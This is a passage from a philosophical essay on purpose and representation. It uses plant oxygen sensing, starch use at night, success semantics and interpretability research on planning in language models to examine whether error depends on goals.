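Plants meet at least one need, energy, by different means. They respire when they have oxygen and ferment sugar when a flood cuts it off. Some older tests for purpose are much easier to pass than Bennett's.

### Feedback, persistence and plasticity

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to define purpose by what a thing does, whatever it is made of. They called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a final condition in which the thing stands in a definite relation to something else. By this definition, a torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully. A clock doesn't, although people make clocks for a purpose, because its hands aren't moving towards any final condition.

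They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague and used *negative feedback* to make the idea more precise. A system has negative feedback if its distance from a goal controls its behavior in a way that reduces that distance. If the ship is to the left of the torpedo's course, the sound from the left is louder and the torpedo turns left. A thermostat works the same way, with the temperature set on its dial as the goal.

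The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that goal-directed behaviour shows *persistence* (it continues towards an outcome despite disturbances) and *plasticity* (it can reach the outcome from different starting points or by different routes). The torpedo has plenty of both. A thermostat is persistent, since it keeps the heating on for longer if someone opens a window, but it has only one way to warm the room.

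A marble in a bowl seems to pass too. It rolls to the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a flick. Up to a point, the force pulling it back grows with its distance from the bottom, as in negative feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the marble because they look for purpose only in *active* behaviour, where the object itself supplies the energy for its response. The marble's energy comes from whoever lifted or flicked it.

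Nagel excluded the marble in another way, by requiring the disturbance and the correction to be independent, so that either could occur without the other. The marble's position determines the force on it, so it can't be off-centre on a slope without a force pulling it back. But a room can get cold while the heating stays off, for example because a wire has come loose. Nagel's condition therefore includes only systems whose corrections can fail.

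None of these tests requires the system to represent its goal. The philosopher Richard Taylor thought this was a mistake, objecting in 1950 that people pursue things that don't exist. An alchemist looking for the philosopher's stone has a purpose, but no signals from the stone can guide him. Israel Scheffler later made the same point about a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. We would still say that the cat is waiting for a mouse.

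The obvious answer is that something inside the cat stands for the missing mouse. The cat's purpose would then depend on that representation, so we couldn't use the purpose to explain how the cat represents mice. Someone who explains content by functions could avoid this circle by saying that the cat crouches because crouching has often led to a mouse in the past.

It is also unclear whose interpretation counts. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss attempts to identify an agent's goals from its behaviour or internal states, and they find technical and conceptual problems with formalising goals at all.

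### What oxygen does in respiration

A plant cell breaks sugar down in stages and passes electrons from the sugar to a chain of proteins in the inner membrane of its *mitochondria*, the compartments where respiration takes place. The proteins use the energy released as electrons move along the chain to pump hydrogen ions across the membrane. The ions flow back through an enzyme that makes ATP, the molecule that powers most of the cell's work. At the end of the chain, each oxygen molecule accepts four electrons and combines with four hydrogen ions to form two molecules of water.

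*Abscisic Acid as an Emerging Modulator of the Responses of Plants* notes that the supply of oxygen affects both the flow of electrons and the production of ATP. Without oxygen to accept the electrons, the electron transport chain stops. Ugalde (2022) explains in *Every breath you don’t take, I’ll be helping you* that the plant then has to rely on the early stages of sugar breakdown and on fermentation. This yields only about two molecules of ATP per molecule of glucose, whereas respiration yields around thirty.

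The respiratory chain slows down when there is less oxygen, as a fire does, but slowing down is not a correction. By the feedback test, respiration on its own is therefore no more purposeful than a fire.

### How a plant detects a shortage

Plants also have a way of responding to the *absence* of oxygen. It depends on a family of proteins called group VII ethylene response factors, or ERFVIIs, which can switch genes on. Castellana, Olmi and colleagues (2026), in *Switching the hypoxic response on and off in plants*, describe how it works:

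1. The cell makes these proteins all the time. An enzyme removes the amino acid at the front of each one, which exposes another amino acid, cysteine.
2. If there is enough oxygen, enzymes called plant cysteine oxidases attach some of it to the cysteine.
3. Other enzymes recognise the altered cysteine, add a further amino acid and mark the protein for destruction.
4. If oxygen is scarce, the oxidases slow down. The proteins survive, collect in the cell's nucleus and switch on genes that help the plant to live with little oxygen, including genes for fermentation.

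Two papers in *Nature* reported this mechanism in 2011. In *Homeostatic response to hypoxia is regulated by the N-end rule pathway*, Gibbs, Lee and colleagues studied mutants of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small relative of mustard, that lacked enzymes needed for the third step. In ordinary air, these plants behaved as though they were short of oxygen. Of 49 genes that a shortage normally switches on throughout a seedling, more than half were already active. The mutants' seeds also germinated better in 3 per cent oxygen, and their seedlings were more likely to survive when the researchers removed the oxygen altogether.

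The same team then made normal plants produce one of the proteins, HRE2, continuously. Its level rose within two hours when oxygen fell, and dropped again when oxygen returned. When the researchers replaced the crucial cysteine with a different amino acid, the protein remained stable even in ordinary air. The other paper, *Oxygen sensing in plants is mediated by an N-end rule pathway* (2011), describes a related protein, RAP2.12. Plants break it down in air, but when oxygen is low, it leaves the cell's outer membrane and builds up in the nucleus.

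There is a good case that ERFVIIs are signs in Millikan's sense. The genes that respond to them get no energy from them, and the response is useful only because oxygen is usually scarce when the proteins persist. A differently shaped protein could do the same job if the genes had evolved to respond to it. Gibbs and colleagues tested a rice protein, SUB1A-1, that starts with the same two amino acids as the ERFVIIs but isn't broken down in air. Its presence therefore doesn't indicate how much oxygen there is.

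The evolutionary history also fits. Land plants commonly have the enzymes that destroy the proteins, but Castellana and colleagues report that only plants with water-carrying vessels have ERFVIIs of this type. These ERFVIIs appeared at about the same time as roots, which often run short of oxygen. An old system for disposing of proteins seems to have evolved into an oxygen sensor.

Natural selection has also adjusted the sensor to different places. According to Manrique Gil, Ubeda Tomas and colleagues (2025), in *Recent advances in the mechanism, transduction, and function of oxygen sensing*, plants from high altitudes keep fewer of these proteins at a given oxygen level, so the thin air doesn't set off the response permanently. As with Dennett's drinks machine in Panama, the right response to the same physical condition depends on where the system is, but the plant has no owner who wanted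 its mechanism changed. If the proteins are about anything, they are probably about a shortage of oxygen by local standards, not a fixed concentration.

A plant's use of oxygen is a more promising case for Bennett than the tree that flowers when it is warm, because the plant gets energy in two ways. But the plant has only a few set responses, and biologists can use the oxygen level and the state of the cell's energy supply to predict when it will switch, so saying that the plant wants energy would add little.

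### Whether the proteins can be wrong about oxygen

In *Nitric Oxide Sensing in Plants Is Mediated by Proteolytic Control*, Gibbs, Md Isa and colleagues (2014) found that the plant can't destroy ERFVIIs without another gas, nitric oxide. When they gave seedlings a chemical that removes nitric oxide, the proteins built up even in ordinary air. HRE2 also built up in mutants that make very little nitric oxide. Manrique Gil and colleagues say researchers still don't know at which step nitric oxide acts.

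So the proteins persist if either gas is scarce. This raises the same problem as the brain state that both dogs and badly lit foxes cause. The proteins could mean "oxygen is low", which is false when only nitric oxide is low, or "oxygen or nitric oxide is low", which is true whichever gas is low. The benefit the plant gets from the response might decide between these readings, and later work makes it easier to ask whether it does.

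Plants constantly give off ethylene, a gas that escapes much more slowly through water than through air. A plant under water therefore fills with ethylene, often before it runs short of oxygen. *Ethylene-mediated nitric oxide depletion pre-adapts plants to hypoxia stress* (Hartman, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed that the ethylene makes the plant produce more of a protein that removes nitric oxide. The ERFVIIs then persist even while oxygen is plentiful. Four hours of ethylene in ordinary air helped more root tips survive a later period without oxygen, but it didn't help mutants that lacked two of the ERFVIIs.

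Low nitric oxide can therefore be an early warning of a flood. On Millikan's approach, the proteins might mean that oxygen is low or soon will be. If a researcher gave a plant ethylene and then left it in fresh air, the proteins would be a false alarm. But most of the genes that respond to low oxygen stayed off until the oxygen fell. They seem to need another signal, perhaps a drop in ATP or a change in calcium. In the early hours of a flood, the proteins prepare the plant for a shortage without making it respond as though the shortage had begun.

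The ERFVIIs also persist after the flood. Akter, Perri and colleagues (2026), in *H2O2 repurposes plant O2 sensing to regulate post-hypoxia responses*, kept seedlings in 0.1 per cent oxygen for 24 hours and then returned them to air. At the end of the 24 hours, mutants without ERFVIIs looked no different from normal seedlings, but far fewer were alive four days later. The return of oxygen produces a burst of hydrogen peroxide, which disables the oxidases, so the ERFVIIs survive for some hours. In that time, they hold back the low-oxygen genes they had switched on earlier and activate others that protect the plant from peroxide damage.

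If the proteins meant only "oxygen is low", they would be false when these seedlings needed them most. *The Cys-Arg/N-End Rule Pathway Is a General Sensor of Abiotic Stress* finds that the pathway controls responses to several kinds of stress, which suggests a wider reading. The proteins' meaning could also depend on the other signals in the cell, as the meaning of "bat" depends on the rest of the conversation. Or the proteins could have effects but no definite meaning.

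The mutants from 2011 are easier to judge. They can't destroy the proteins, so they switch on genes for fermentation even in normal air, and selection explains why this is a malfunction. So functions give us a standard for whether the whole system is working, even where they don't determine exactly what each protein represents.

### How a plant makes its starch last until dawn

During the day, *Arabidopsis* stores part of the sugar it makes as starch, which it lives on at night. It uses the starch at a nearly constant rate, and about 95 per cent is gone by dawn. Using it faster would starve the plant before morning, and using it more slowly would make it grow less than it could.

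Graf, Schlereth and colleagues (2010), in *Circadian control of carbohydrate availability for growth in Arabidopsis plants at night*, took plants used to 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness and put them in the dark after only eight hours of light. The plants had less starch than usual and a longer night ahead. At their normal rate of use, the starch would have run out well before dawn, but the plants immediately began using it more slowly, and it lasted the night.

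Scialdone, Mugford and colleagues (2013), in *Arabidopsis plants perform arithmetic division to prevent starvation at night*, proposed that the plant follows a simple rule:

rate of starch use = starch remaining ÷ hours until the usual dawn

Suppose a leaf stores 5 units of starch for each hour of normal light. The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate the rule, but the researchers tested all four conditions.

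| Condition | Starch at the start of darkness | Hours to the usual dawn | Starch used per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal 12-hour day | 60 | 12 | 5 |
| Darkness after 8 hours | 40 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Darkness after 16 hours | 80 | 8 | 10 |
| 12-hour day in dim light | 30 | 12 | 2.5 |

The rule also explains why the rate stays constant through the night. Four hours into a normal night, the leaf has 40 units left and 8 hours to go, so the rate is still 5 units an hour.

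Plants adjust how fast they use starch during the night, rather than keeping to a rate set at dusk. Scialdone and colleagues showed this by switching the lights on two hours into the night and leaving them on for five hours, by which time the plants had about as much starch as at dusk. With 60 units and only 5 hours left, the rule requires 12 units an hour. The plants did use starch significantly faster than before the interruption.

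The plant's timing comes from its *circadian clock*, an internal cycle of roughly 24 hours, which can mistime the next dawn. One mutant has a fast clock and runs out of starch about 21 hours after dawn, even if night comes early. *Regulatory principles and experimental approaches to the circadian control of starch turnover* reports that normal plants run out about 24 hours after the last dawn, however long researchers make the cycle of light and dark, so on a 28-hour cycle they would have no starch for about the last four hours. Normal plants also use their starch too fast if darkness falls only six hours after dawn, although they adapt within a few days if this keeps happening.

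This is a clearer example of error than the oxygen sensor. Nothing in the normal plant is broken, just as nothing is wrong with the frog that snaps at a pellet. The clock could also be read as indicating only how long ago the last dawn was, which it gets right on a 28-hour cycle. But the plant benefits from the clock's timing only if it matches the *next* dawn, so Millikan would say that the clock is wrong.

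Starch use also passes the older tests for purpose. The plant supplies the energy, corrects its rate after disturbances and reaches the same result from different starting points. Starch and time can vary independently, as Nagel required. However, the plant can't receive signals from the next dawn, because it hasn't happened yet. Like Scheffler's cat, the plant adjusts to something absent, and it can do this only because it has an internal clock.

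That doesn't mean the plant represents a goal. The clock may stand for the time left until dawn, but nothing in the proposed rule stands for the outcome of the starch lasting until then. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama set a higher standard, that a goal-directed system must start an action in relation to a goal, adjust it along the way, and end it appropriately, for example by registering success or giving up. The plant clearly adjusts its rate, but it is doubtful that anything in it registers success.

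### Symbols or parts of a mechanism

Scialdone and colleagues suggested how chemistry could do the division. They assumed a molecule S, whose quantity matches the amount of starch, and a molecule T, which the clock controls. In one version, S attaches to starch grains and lets other molecules break them down, while T detaches S. T declines as dawn approaches, so more S stays attached and each remaining unit of starch breaks down faster. In another version, T increases towards dawn and works together with S. Both versions fit the measurements equally well.

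Nobody had identified S or T when they proposed this. They found one mutant that failed to slow its starch breakdown when night came early, and suggested that the enzyme it lacked might be where the plant combines the two kinds of information. *Dynamical feedback between circadian clock and sucrose availability explains adaptive response* proposes instead that a shortage of sugar resets the clock, which then changes how the plant stores and uses starch. So the evidence shows that the plant behaves *as if* it divided, but not that it contains one symbol for starch and another for time.

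Even if S and T exist, calling them symbols may seem extravagant. Scialdone and colleagues point out that a reaction between two substances can multiply one concentration by the other, but we don't say that vinegar and baking soda do arithmetic when they react. Similarly, a water tank could empty at a steady rate and run dry at dawn if the right valve opened gradually through the night. The water and the valve would explain this completely, and one could say the same about S and T.

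But the baking soda doesn't stand for anything, whereas T would be useful only because its quantity matched the time until dawn. If an engineer connected the valve to a clock, we would naturally say that the valve's position indicated the time. A complete chemical explanation doesn't rule this out, just as it didn't for the bacterium that swims towards sugar.

Philosophers and biologists who study plant cognition have had a similar dispute about leaves. The philosopher Paco Calvo pointed to a mallow whose leaves follow the sun by day and turn at night to face the coming sunrise. They keep doing this for several days in the dark. Calvo argued that a plant that prepares for a sunrise it can't yet detect meets a common requirement for representation, which is that something inside the system stands in for what is absent. The starch experiments support the same argument, with the advantage that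 researchers varied the starch and the timing separately.

In 2019, Lincoln Taiz and other plant biologists replied to claims of this sort, arguing that plants have no neurons or brains and are almost certainly not conscious, and that natural selection built their responses into their genes. This is a strong argument against the view that plants have experiences, but a weaker one against the claim that they use signs, since a frog's snap is also largely inherited.

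Dretske held that the content of a state explains behaviour only if learning is involved, and the evidence that plants learn in this way is poor. In 2016, Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings had learned to grow towards a fan because its breeze had come before light. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants in 2020 and found no sign of such learning.

T would come closer to being a symbol than the ERFVIIs do, because the plant would combine it with S to get a result that depends on both. But the plant couldn't copy T for another use, ask whether it was correct, or form a new combination such as "half the time until dawn". The starch mechanism therefore contains very limited symbols at most, and the ERFVIIs are better described as signals.

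The six positions would describe the plant as follows:

- Sloman would say that the plant meets only a few of his conditions for using symbols.
- Searle would say that the plant has only as-if intentionality, and that the division exists in the scientists' description of it.
- Grice's followers would say that the proteins can be natural signs of low oxygen, as spots are of measles, but that nobody means anything by them.
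- Millikan and Papineau would say that the proteins and the clock can represent conditions, and get them wrong, because of the functions that evolution gave them.
- Jonas would find a purpose even in respiration, since the plant's cells need it to stay alive, whereas Haugeland would say that the plant understands nothing because it doesn't care whether it is right.
- Dennett would ascribe beliefs and goals to the plant only as far as this helped us to predict it, and the formula for starch leaves them little to do.

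Sloman's example still holds, since respiration and photosynthesis involve use without an explicit goal. But we shouldn't conclude that plants use only substances and never signs. The better contrast is between oxygen accepting electrons and a protein persisting because oxygen is scarce, both of which happen in the same cell.

Starch use may support Sloman's further claim that something can use a symbol without having a goal, if the clock's signal counts as a simple symbol for the time until dawn. The plant has no represented goal that we know of, but it does have functions, because natural selection favoured plants whose starch lasted through the night. So the plant, like the small machine with numbered cells, gives us no example of a symbol without a function.

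## Whether truth and error depend on goals

A leaf's internal clock can be wrong about when the next dawn will come, unlike its intake of oxygen, which can't be wrong about anything. Millikan explains this difference in terms of functions, so in her view error requires some kind of purpose. Sloman found a version of the problem in ordinary computers, where it is hard to say what makes one symbol mean "true" and another "false".

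### Swapping true and false

A computer's circuits work with two values, which engineers write as 1 and 0. The manual may state that 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false". On that reading, an AND circuit gives "true" only if both its inputs are true. But someone could read the same circuit with 1 as "false" and 0 as "true".

| Inputs | Output | With 1 as "true" | With 1 as "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
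| 1, 1 | 1 | true, true: true | false, false: false |
| 1, 0 | 0 | true, false: false | false, true: true |
| 0, 1 | 0 | false, true: false | true, false: true |
| 0, 0 | 0 | false, false: false | true, true: true |

The last column is the table for OR, which is false only if both inputs are false. The same swap turns an OR circuit into AND and leaves NOT as it was. Logicians call this symmetry *duality*. We could not tell which reading was right by watching the circuits handle 1s and 0s, however long we watched.

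Conditional instructions don't settle whether 1 means "true" or "false". The small machine with numbered cells stops if its test of "cell 7 exceeds 5" gives 1. If we read 1 as "false", we can take the test to be "cell 7 is 5 or less" and say that the machine stops unless this is true. Programs that derive conclusions from premises don't settle it either, because on the swapped reading they derive falsehoods from falsehoods.

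The two readings still agree about when the machine makes a mistake. Suppose a fault makes the test give 1 when cell 7 holds 3. The 1 then means either that "cell 7 exceeds 5" is true or that "cell 7 is 5 or less" is false, and both claims are wrong. But we call this a fault only because engineers built the circuit to compare numbers. Without that purpose, we would need another reason to say that the circuit got something wrong rather than just did what such circuits do.

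### Checking, storing and wanting

Sloman suggested three things that could distinguish truth from falsehood. One is that some programs check their stored sentences and throw out any that fail, so "true" could be the value of the sentences that survive. Sloman warned that the checks may contain errors. It is also unclear why throwing out a sentence should count as judging it false. A journalist might keep a file of false rumours and delete any that turn out to be true. The sentences left in the file have survived her checks, but they are false, and she uses them to warn her readers.

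Another suggestion is to adopt the convention that storing a sentence asserts it, so the program no longer needs the word "true". The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (not the Ramsey who wrote *Representation Reconsidered*) had made a similar point about English in *Facts and Propositions*, a symposium with G. E. Moore (Ramsey and Moore, 1927). He held that putting "it is true that" in front of "Caesar was murdered" adds nothing to its meaning.

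A convention like this treats the two values differently, but it doesn't determine which is truth. Suppose a new hotel clerk finds a list of sentences such as "Room 12 is free." If the previous clerk sent guests to the rooms on the list, she was listing truths. If she sent them only to the other rooms, she was listing falsehoods. We can tell which she was doing because we know she wanted to give her guests empty rooms.

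Sloman's remaining suggestion, which he thought went deeper, appeals to wants of this kind. On this account, truth is the value of the beliefs that generally enable a system to satisfy its desires by rational planning. He said "generally" because a true belief can lead to a disastrous plan if the planner combines it with a false one or reasons badly. Satisfying one desire may also frustrate a more important one.

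### Success semantics

Philosophers have developed this idea into a theory called *success semantics*. Ramsey's example was a chicken that avoids a sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. He said we might call this behaviour a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so the belief is true if and only if they are. He intended this account only for simple beliefs, not for those that people express in words.

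In 1990, the philosopher J. T. Whyte extended this idea to all beliefs. *Success semantics* (Nanay 2012) quotes his principle, which is roughly that a belief's truth condition is whatever would ensure that actions caused by the belief and a desire together fulfil that desire.

Suppose a cleaning robot drives to its charger when a certain bit is 1 and keeps cleaning when the bit is 0. Its goal is to clean as much floor as possible without running out of power. If the battery is low, driving to the charger keeps the robot from stopping mid-job. If the battery is full, the trip wastes cleaning time. The trip therefore serves the robot's goal if and only if the battery is low, so the 1 means that the battery is low.

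This result depends on both parts of the robot's desire. If it wanted only to avoid running flat, an unnecessary trip would do no harm. The trip would succeed whenever the charger worked, so the 1 would mean something more like "the charger works".

Suppose that someone installs the battery sensor back to front, so that the bit is 1 when the battery is full and 0 when it is low. If the bit means whatever regularly causes it, then 1 now means "full" and is always right. Success semantics implies that 1 still means "low", because a trip to the charger is useful when the battery is low, and so the robot is wrong every time. This surely better describes a robot that queues for the charger with a full battery and later runs out of power elsewhere. This is a good reason to think that goals can explain errors that causes alone don't.

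Success doesn't fully settle Sloman's puzzle, because we could still read the 1 as denying "the battery is fine" instead of affirming "the battery is low". Ramsey would see no difference between these readings. He thought that disbelieving a sentence and believing its negation are the same attitude, because they share many of their causes and effects.

Truth itself doesn't depend on what anyone wants. If the 1 means that the battery is low, then it is true whenever the battery is low, whatever the robot's goals are. Those goals matter earlier, in giving the bit that meaning. Ramsey drew a similar distinction when he said that once we have analysed judgment, we have solved the problem of truth. *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection* (Wrenn, 2021) discusses how someone who thinks there is little more to truth than this could explain why true beliefs help people to succeed. We can say that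 the traveller reached the station because she believed it was on the left and it was on the left, without using the word "true". Critics reply that such explanations, taken one at a time, leave out what the successes have in common.

### Desires, obstacles and idle beliefs

Whyte explains the content of beliefs by what would fulfil desires, but desires have content too. If we explain a desire by what it would bring about if the agent's beliefs were true, the explanation is circular. Interpretationists can accept this circularity because they ascribe beliefs and desires together, but Whyte wanted to explain content in terms of things that have none.

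He therefore started with basic desires. A basic desire is for whatever would both end it and encourage the agent to repeat what led to that result. The second requirement is needed for cases like one in *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions*, in which a glass of sour milk ends someone's desire for food. She won't drink it again the next time she is hungry, so sour milk is not what she wanted.

Whyte saw that this isn't enough. A woman who wants real cherries but can't distinguish them from imitations will enjoy the imitations and buy them again. He proposed that she wants whatever would still satisfy her however much her senses improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that we can't say what counts as an improvement without assuming something about what she wants. A defender could fall back on simpler desires, such as a craving for a certain taste, which the imitations do satisfy. That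 would give the theory a foundation, but the defender would still have to explain how anyone comes to want real cherries.

The cleaning robot doesn't have even a simple craving unless the results of its actions change what it does. If it only follows its wiring, its "desire" is its owner's. The meaning of its bit would change if the owner put the robot to another use, just as the meaning of the state in Dennett's drinks machine changed when the machine was moved to Panama.

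Another difficulty is that true beliefs don't guarantee success. In Nanay's example, someone believes correctly that there are cookies in the kitchen cupboard, but the cupboard is locked. Whyte answers that people who act also believe nothing will get in their way, and that in this case that belief is false. Nanay replies that people often try things without being sure they will work. If we define the extra belief as whatever would make success certain, the theory becomes true by definition and explains nothing.

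Nanay keeps the theory only for the states that directly guide movement, and claims only that success is more likely when those states are correct. Suppose people throw a basketball while wearing goggles that shift everything they see to the left. They miss at first, but learn to hit the basket with practice. When they take the goggles off, they miss again, although their beliefs about where the basket is haven't changed. Nanay concludes that the state guiding the throw isn't a belief, but can still be wrong about the basket's position. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that this revised theory also fails.

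Uncertainty is also a problem for the view that success fixes a belief's content. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* describes Ida, who half believes a claim. Someone offers her a free bet that pays $500 if the claim is false, and she accepts because she can't lose. Her half-belief has contributed to an action that succeeds if the claim is false. If success fixed the half-belief's content directly, that content would be the opposite of the claim.

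Finally, people never act on many of their beliefs. Ramsey allowed that a belief may lead to action only in particular circumstances, and Whyte's principle concerns what a belief *would* cause. Someone who believes that Caesar was murdered could use this belief to win a quiz. But she wins by giving the answer on the quiz card, so if the card is wrong, she could win with a false belief. For her success to depend on how Caesar died, she would have to want to say how he really died, and that desire is already about Caesar. Success semantics therefore works better for beliefs about low batteries than for beliefs about ancient history, where people's concepts have to get much of their content in some other way.

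### Cows and horses

Fodor's theory of *asymmetric dependence* explains error without desires or functions. Take again the man who mistakes a cow for a horse, perhaps on a dark night. By the conditions set out in *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, his thought means *horse* if:

1. it is a law that horses cause the thought;
2. anything else that causes it does so only because horses do, and horses don't depend on those other things in return;
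3. this dependence holds at the time, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

We can test the second condition by imagining each link broken in turn. If horses no longer made the man think "horse", cows wouldn't either. But if he bought better glasses and stopped mistaking cows for horses, horses would still make him think "horse". So his thought means *horse*, not *horse or cow on a dark night*.

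The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. The dogs salivated at a bell because they already salivated at food, but salivating was not a thought about food.

None of the conditions involves a purpose. If they are right, a creature with no wants and no evolutionary history could still mistake a cow for a horse. However, a drug or an electrode could presumably produce the same brain state even if horses didn't, which violates the second condition. A loose wire that sets the cleaning robot's bit to 1 raises the same problem. The wire's effect doesn't depend on low batteries, so the theory can't explain why the bit is wrong.

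Cold weather raises a different problem because it lowers the battery's voltage, so a sensor that measures voltage may set the bit to 1 while there is plenty of charge left. Cold and low charge both affect the bit only by lowering the voltage. The basic law therefore seems to connect the bit with low voltage, which would make the bit right on a cold day. The encyclopedia entry describes the same difficulty for vision, where a thought might mean the pattern an animal produces on the retina instead of the animal. We can say that the bit is about charge if we consider what the robot needs, but we can't appeal to those needs under Fodor's theory.

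Critics also ask why a cow should be able to cause the thought only because horses can. The natural answer is that the thought means *horse* and the man has misidentified the cow, but this assumes the meaning that the theory was supposed to explain. Fodor could fairly reply that his theory requires only that the dependence exist, whatever produces it. We would still need evidence that it exists. The obvious evidence is that the man changes his mind when he gets closer to the cow, which he does because he is trying to identify the animal correctly. Purposes may therefore help us find the dependence even if they are not part of it.

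### Testing a network for mistakes

Researchers who want to know why a language model fails need a test for error that they can apply to its internal states. Harding (2023) proposed one in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. She suggests that a pattern of the vectors a network computes for its inputs partway through its layers represents a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, if the pattern meets three criteria.

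- *Information*: the vectors carry information about the property. Researchers test this by training a *probe*, a small separate program, to predict the property from the vectors. It must also succeed on inputs that it hasn't seen before.
- *Use*: the network uses this information to perform its task. Researchers test this by changing a vector so that it carries less information about the property but as much as before about everything else. The output should then get worse in the way they would expect.
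- *Misrepresentation*: the vector for a particular input could be wrong about the property. If it is, changing it to match the real property should improve the output.

Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If researchers remove the information that the subject is singular, the model should give each verb about 50 per cent. If it switches to "was" instead, they have disturbed something else. This is a real risk because one vector carries information about many properties, and no one knows exactly how the later layers use it. Harding therefore recommends checking each change with several probes.

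Her example of a mistake involves a version of BERT that labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. If it labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, a researcher might suspect that it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can test this by changing the vector so that the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, this supports the suspicion.

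These tests explicitly assume a task. Harding defines a task as a set of inputs with a "goodness measure" that ranks the outputs, and calls her notion of representation "task-relative". The researcher chooses the task, and the network needn't represent it as a goal. But suppose a researcher wanted BERT to reproduce the judgments of a learner who mistakes "waltzes" for a verb. Correcting the vector would then make the output worse, so the test would no longer find a misrepresentation, even though nothing inside BERT would have changed and "waltzes" would still be a noun.

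Some later work omits the misrepresentation criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its purposes, and tests whether a model uses a representation by pushing a vector towards falsity and checking whether the model's answers get worse. Judging whether the answers are worse still requires a standard.

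Researchers could remove the standard by counting any effect on the output as use, which is close to Baker and colleagues' definition. They could then explain what a network does without saying that it does anything well or badly, but they would still have to explain what makes a vector wrong. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, a state can't carry false information in Dretske's sense. Harding's statistical notion allows exceptions, but an exception isn't always an error. A tree usually adds one ring a year, but in a very bad year it may add none. If a twelve-year-old tree has eleven rings, a forester who relies on them will get its age wrong, but the tree hasn't made an error.

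BERT differs from the tree because its later layers respond to the vector for "waltzes" as they do to the vectors for verbs. Perhaps this is enough to make the vector mean "verb", and therefore be false, without any task. But this would explain only occasional errors, because it relies on the vectors usually matching the words. It can't explain the error in the back-to-front battery sensor, whose bit matches a full battery every time. To say that the cleaning robot is always wrong, we have to say what the bit is for. The designer's purpose is enough to establish this, even if the robot represents no goal of its own.

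## Whether language models use symbols for goals

A designer's purpose can settle what a robot's bit is for, but nobody designs the individual states inside a language model. They form during training, which at first only requires the model to predict text. Researchers have examined these states to see whether they only help with prediction or also represent something the model is going to bring about.

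### A board the network never saw

In the game of Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Knowing which moves are legal therefore requires keeping track of the colours of the discs on the board.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, of the same type as a language model, to predict the next move in lists of board game moves such as "D3, C5, F6". They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board. In the larger of their two collections of games, a computer had picked every move at random from the legal ones, so no player in those games was trying to win.

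The network learned to predict legal moves with very few errors. Li and colleagues then trained probes to identify what was on each square from the network's activity. They also changed that activity to encode a different board, for example one with a single disc's colour switched. The network now predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no real game could have produced it. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the encoding was simpler than it had seemed. The network encodes which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, and adding a vector to its activity is enough to switch a disc's encoded owner.

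The encoded board records the present position, not a plan, and the network predicts a foolish move as readily as a clever one if both are legal. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) nevertheless lists these results as evidence that networks can develop "internal planning representations" by learning to predict the next step. The experiments support a weaker grade of purpose, which is function. Training kept the states that track the board because they improved the predictions, and an edited board is an error by that standard.

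This function may also limit what the states represent. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues further trained an Othello network to report the whole board. It got some squares wrong, but the boards it reported often allowed the same next moves as the real ones. The network seems to keep the information it needs to predict the next move and to represent the rest less accurately, much as a hungry rat can ignore the texture of the walls.

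Sloman could cite the network as another system that refers to things without representing a goal. It is a better example than the machine with numbered cells, because no engineer decided which vector would stand for which disc. Millikan could cite it too, since training gave the vectors a function.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end on the right sound. A model could look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it could choose the rhyming word first and write a line that leads to it.

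In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers separated the model's activity into *features*, each of which tends to respond to one concept. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the new line ended with "a powerful habit".

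Nainani and colleagues turned this into a general test. They say a model is planning for a later word if it has a feature that points towards that word, and if suppressing the feature early on changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word. When they gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, it wrote, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but no feature passed the test. The features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word, so the model had improvised the rhyme.

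The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. After writing the name of the list, it could close the bracket, which would sort the pairs by their first items, or write a comma and add an instruction to sort by the second. It wrote the comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed a feature for the "1" that comes later in that instruction, the model closed the bracket and the program failed. Of the 60 tasks they examined, all of which the model could solve, they classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. The rest fit neither category or were too ambiguous to classify.

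They also tested the base version of the model, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. It solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for both the right formula and a wrong one, and followed the wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the features for the wrong formula, it wrote the right one. So learning to predict text had already produced some planning, and later training seems to have improved the model's choice between plans.

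### Working back from a word

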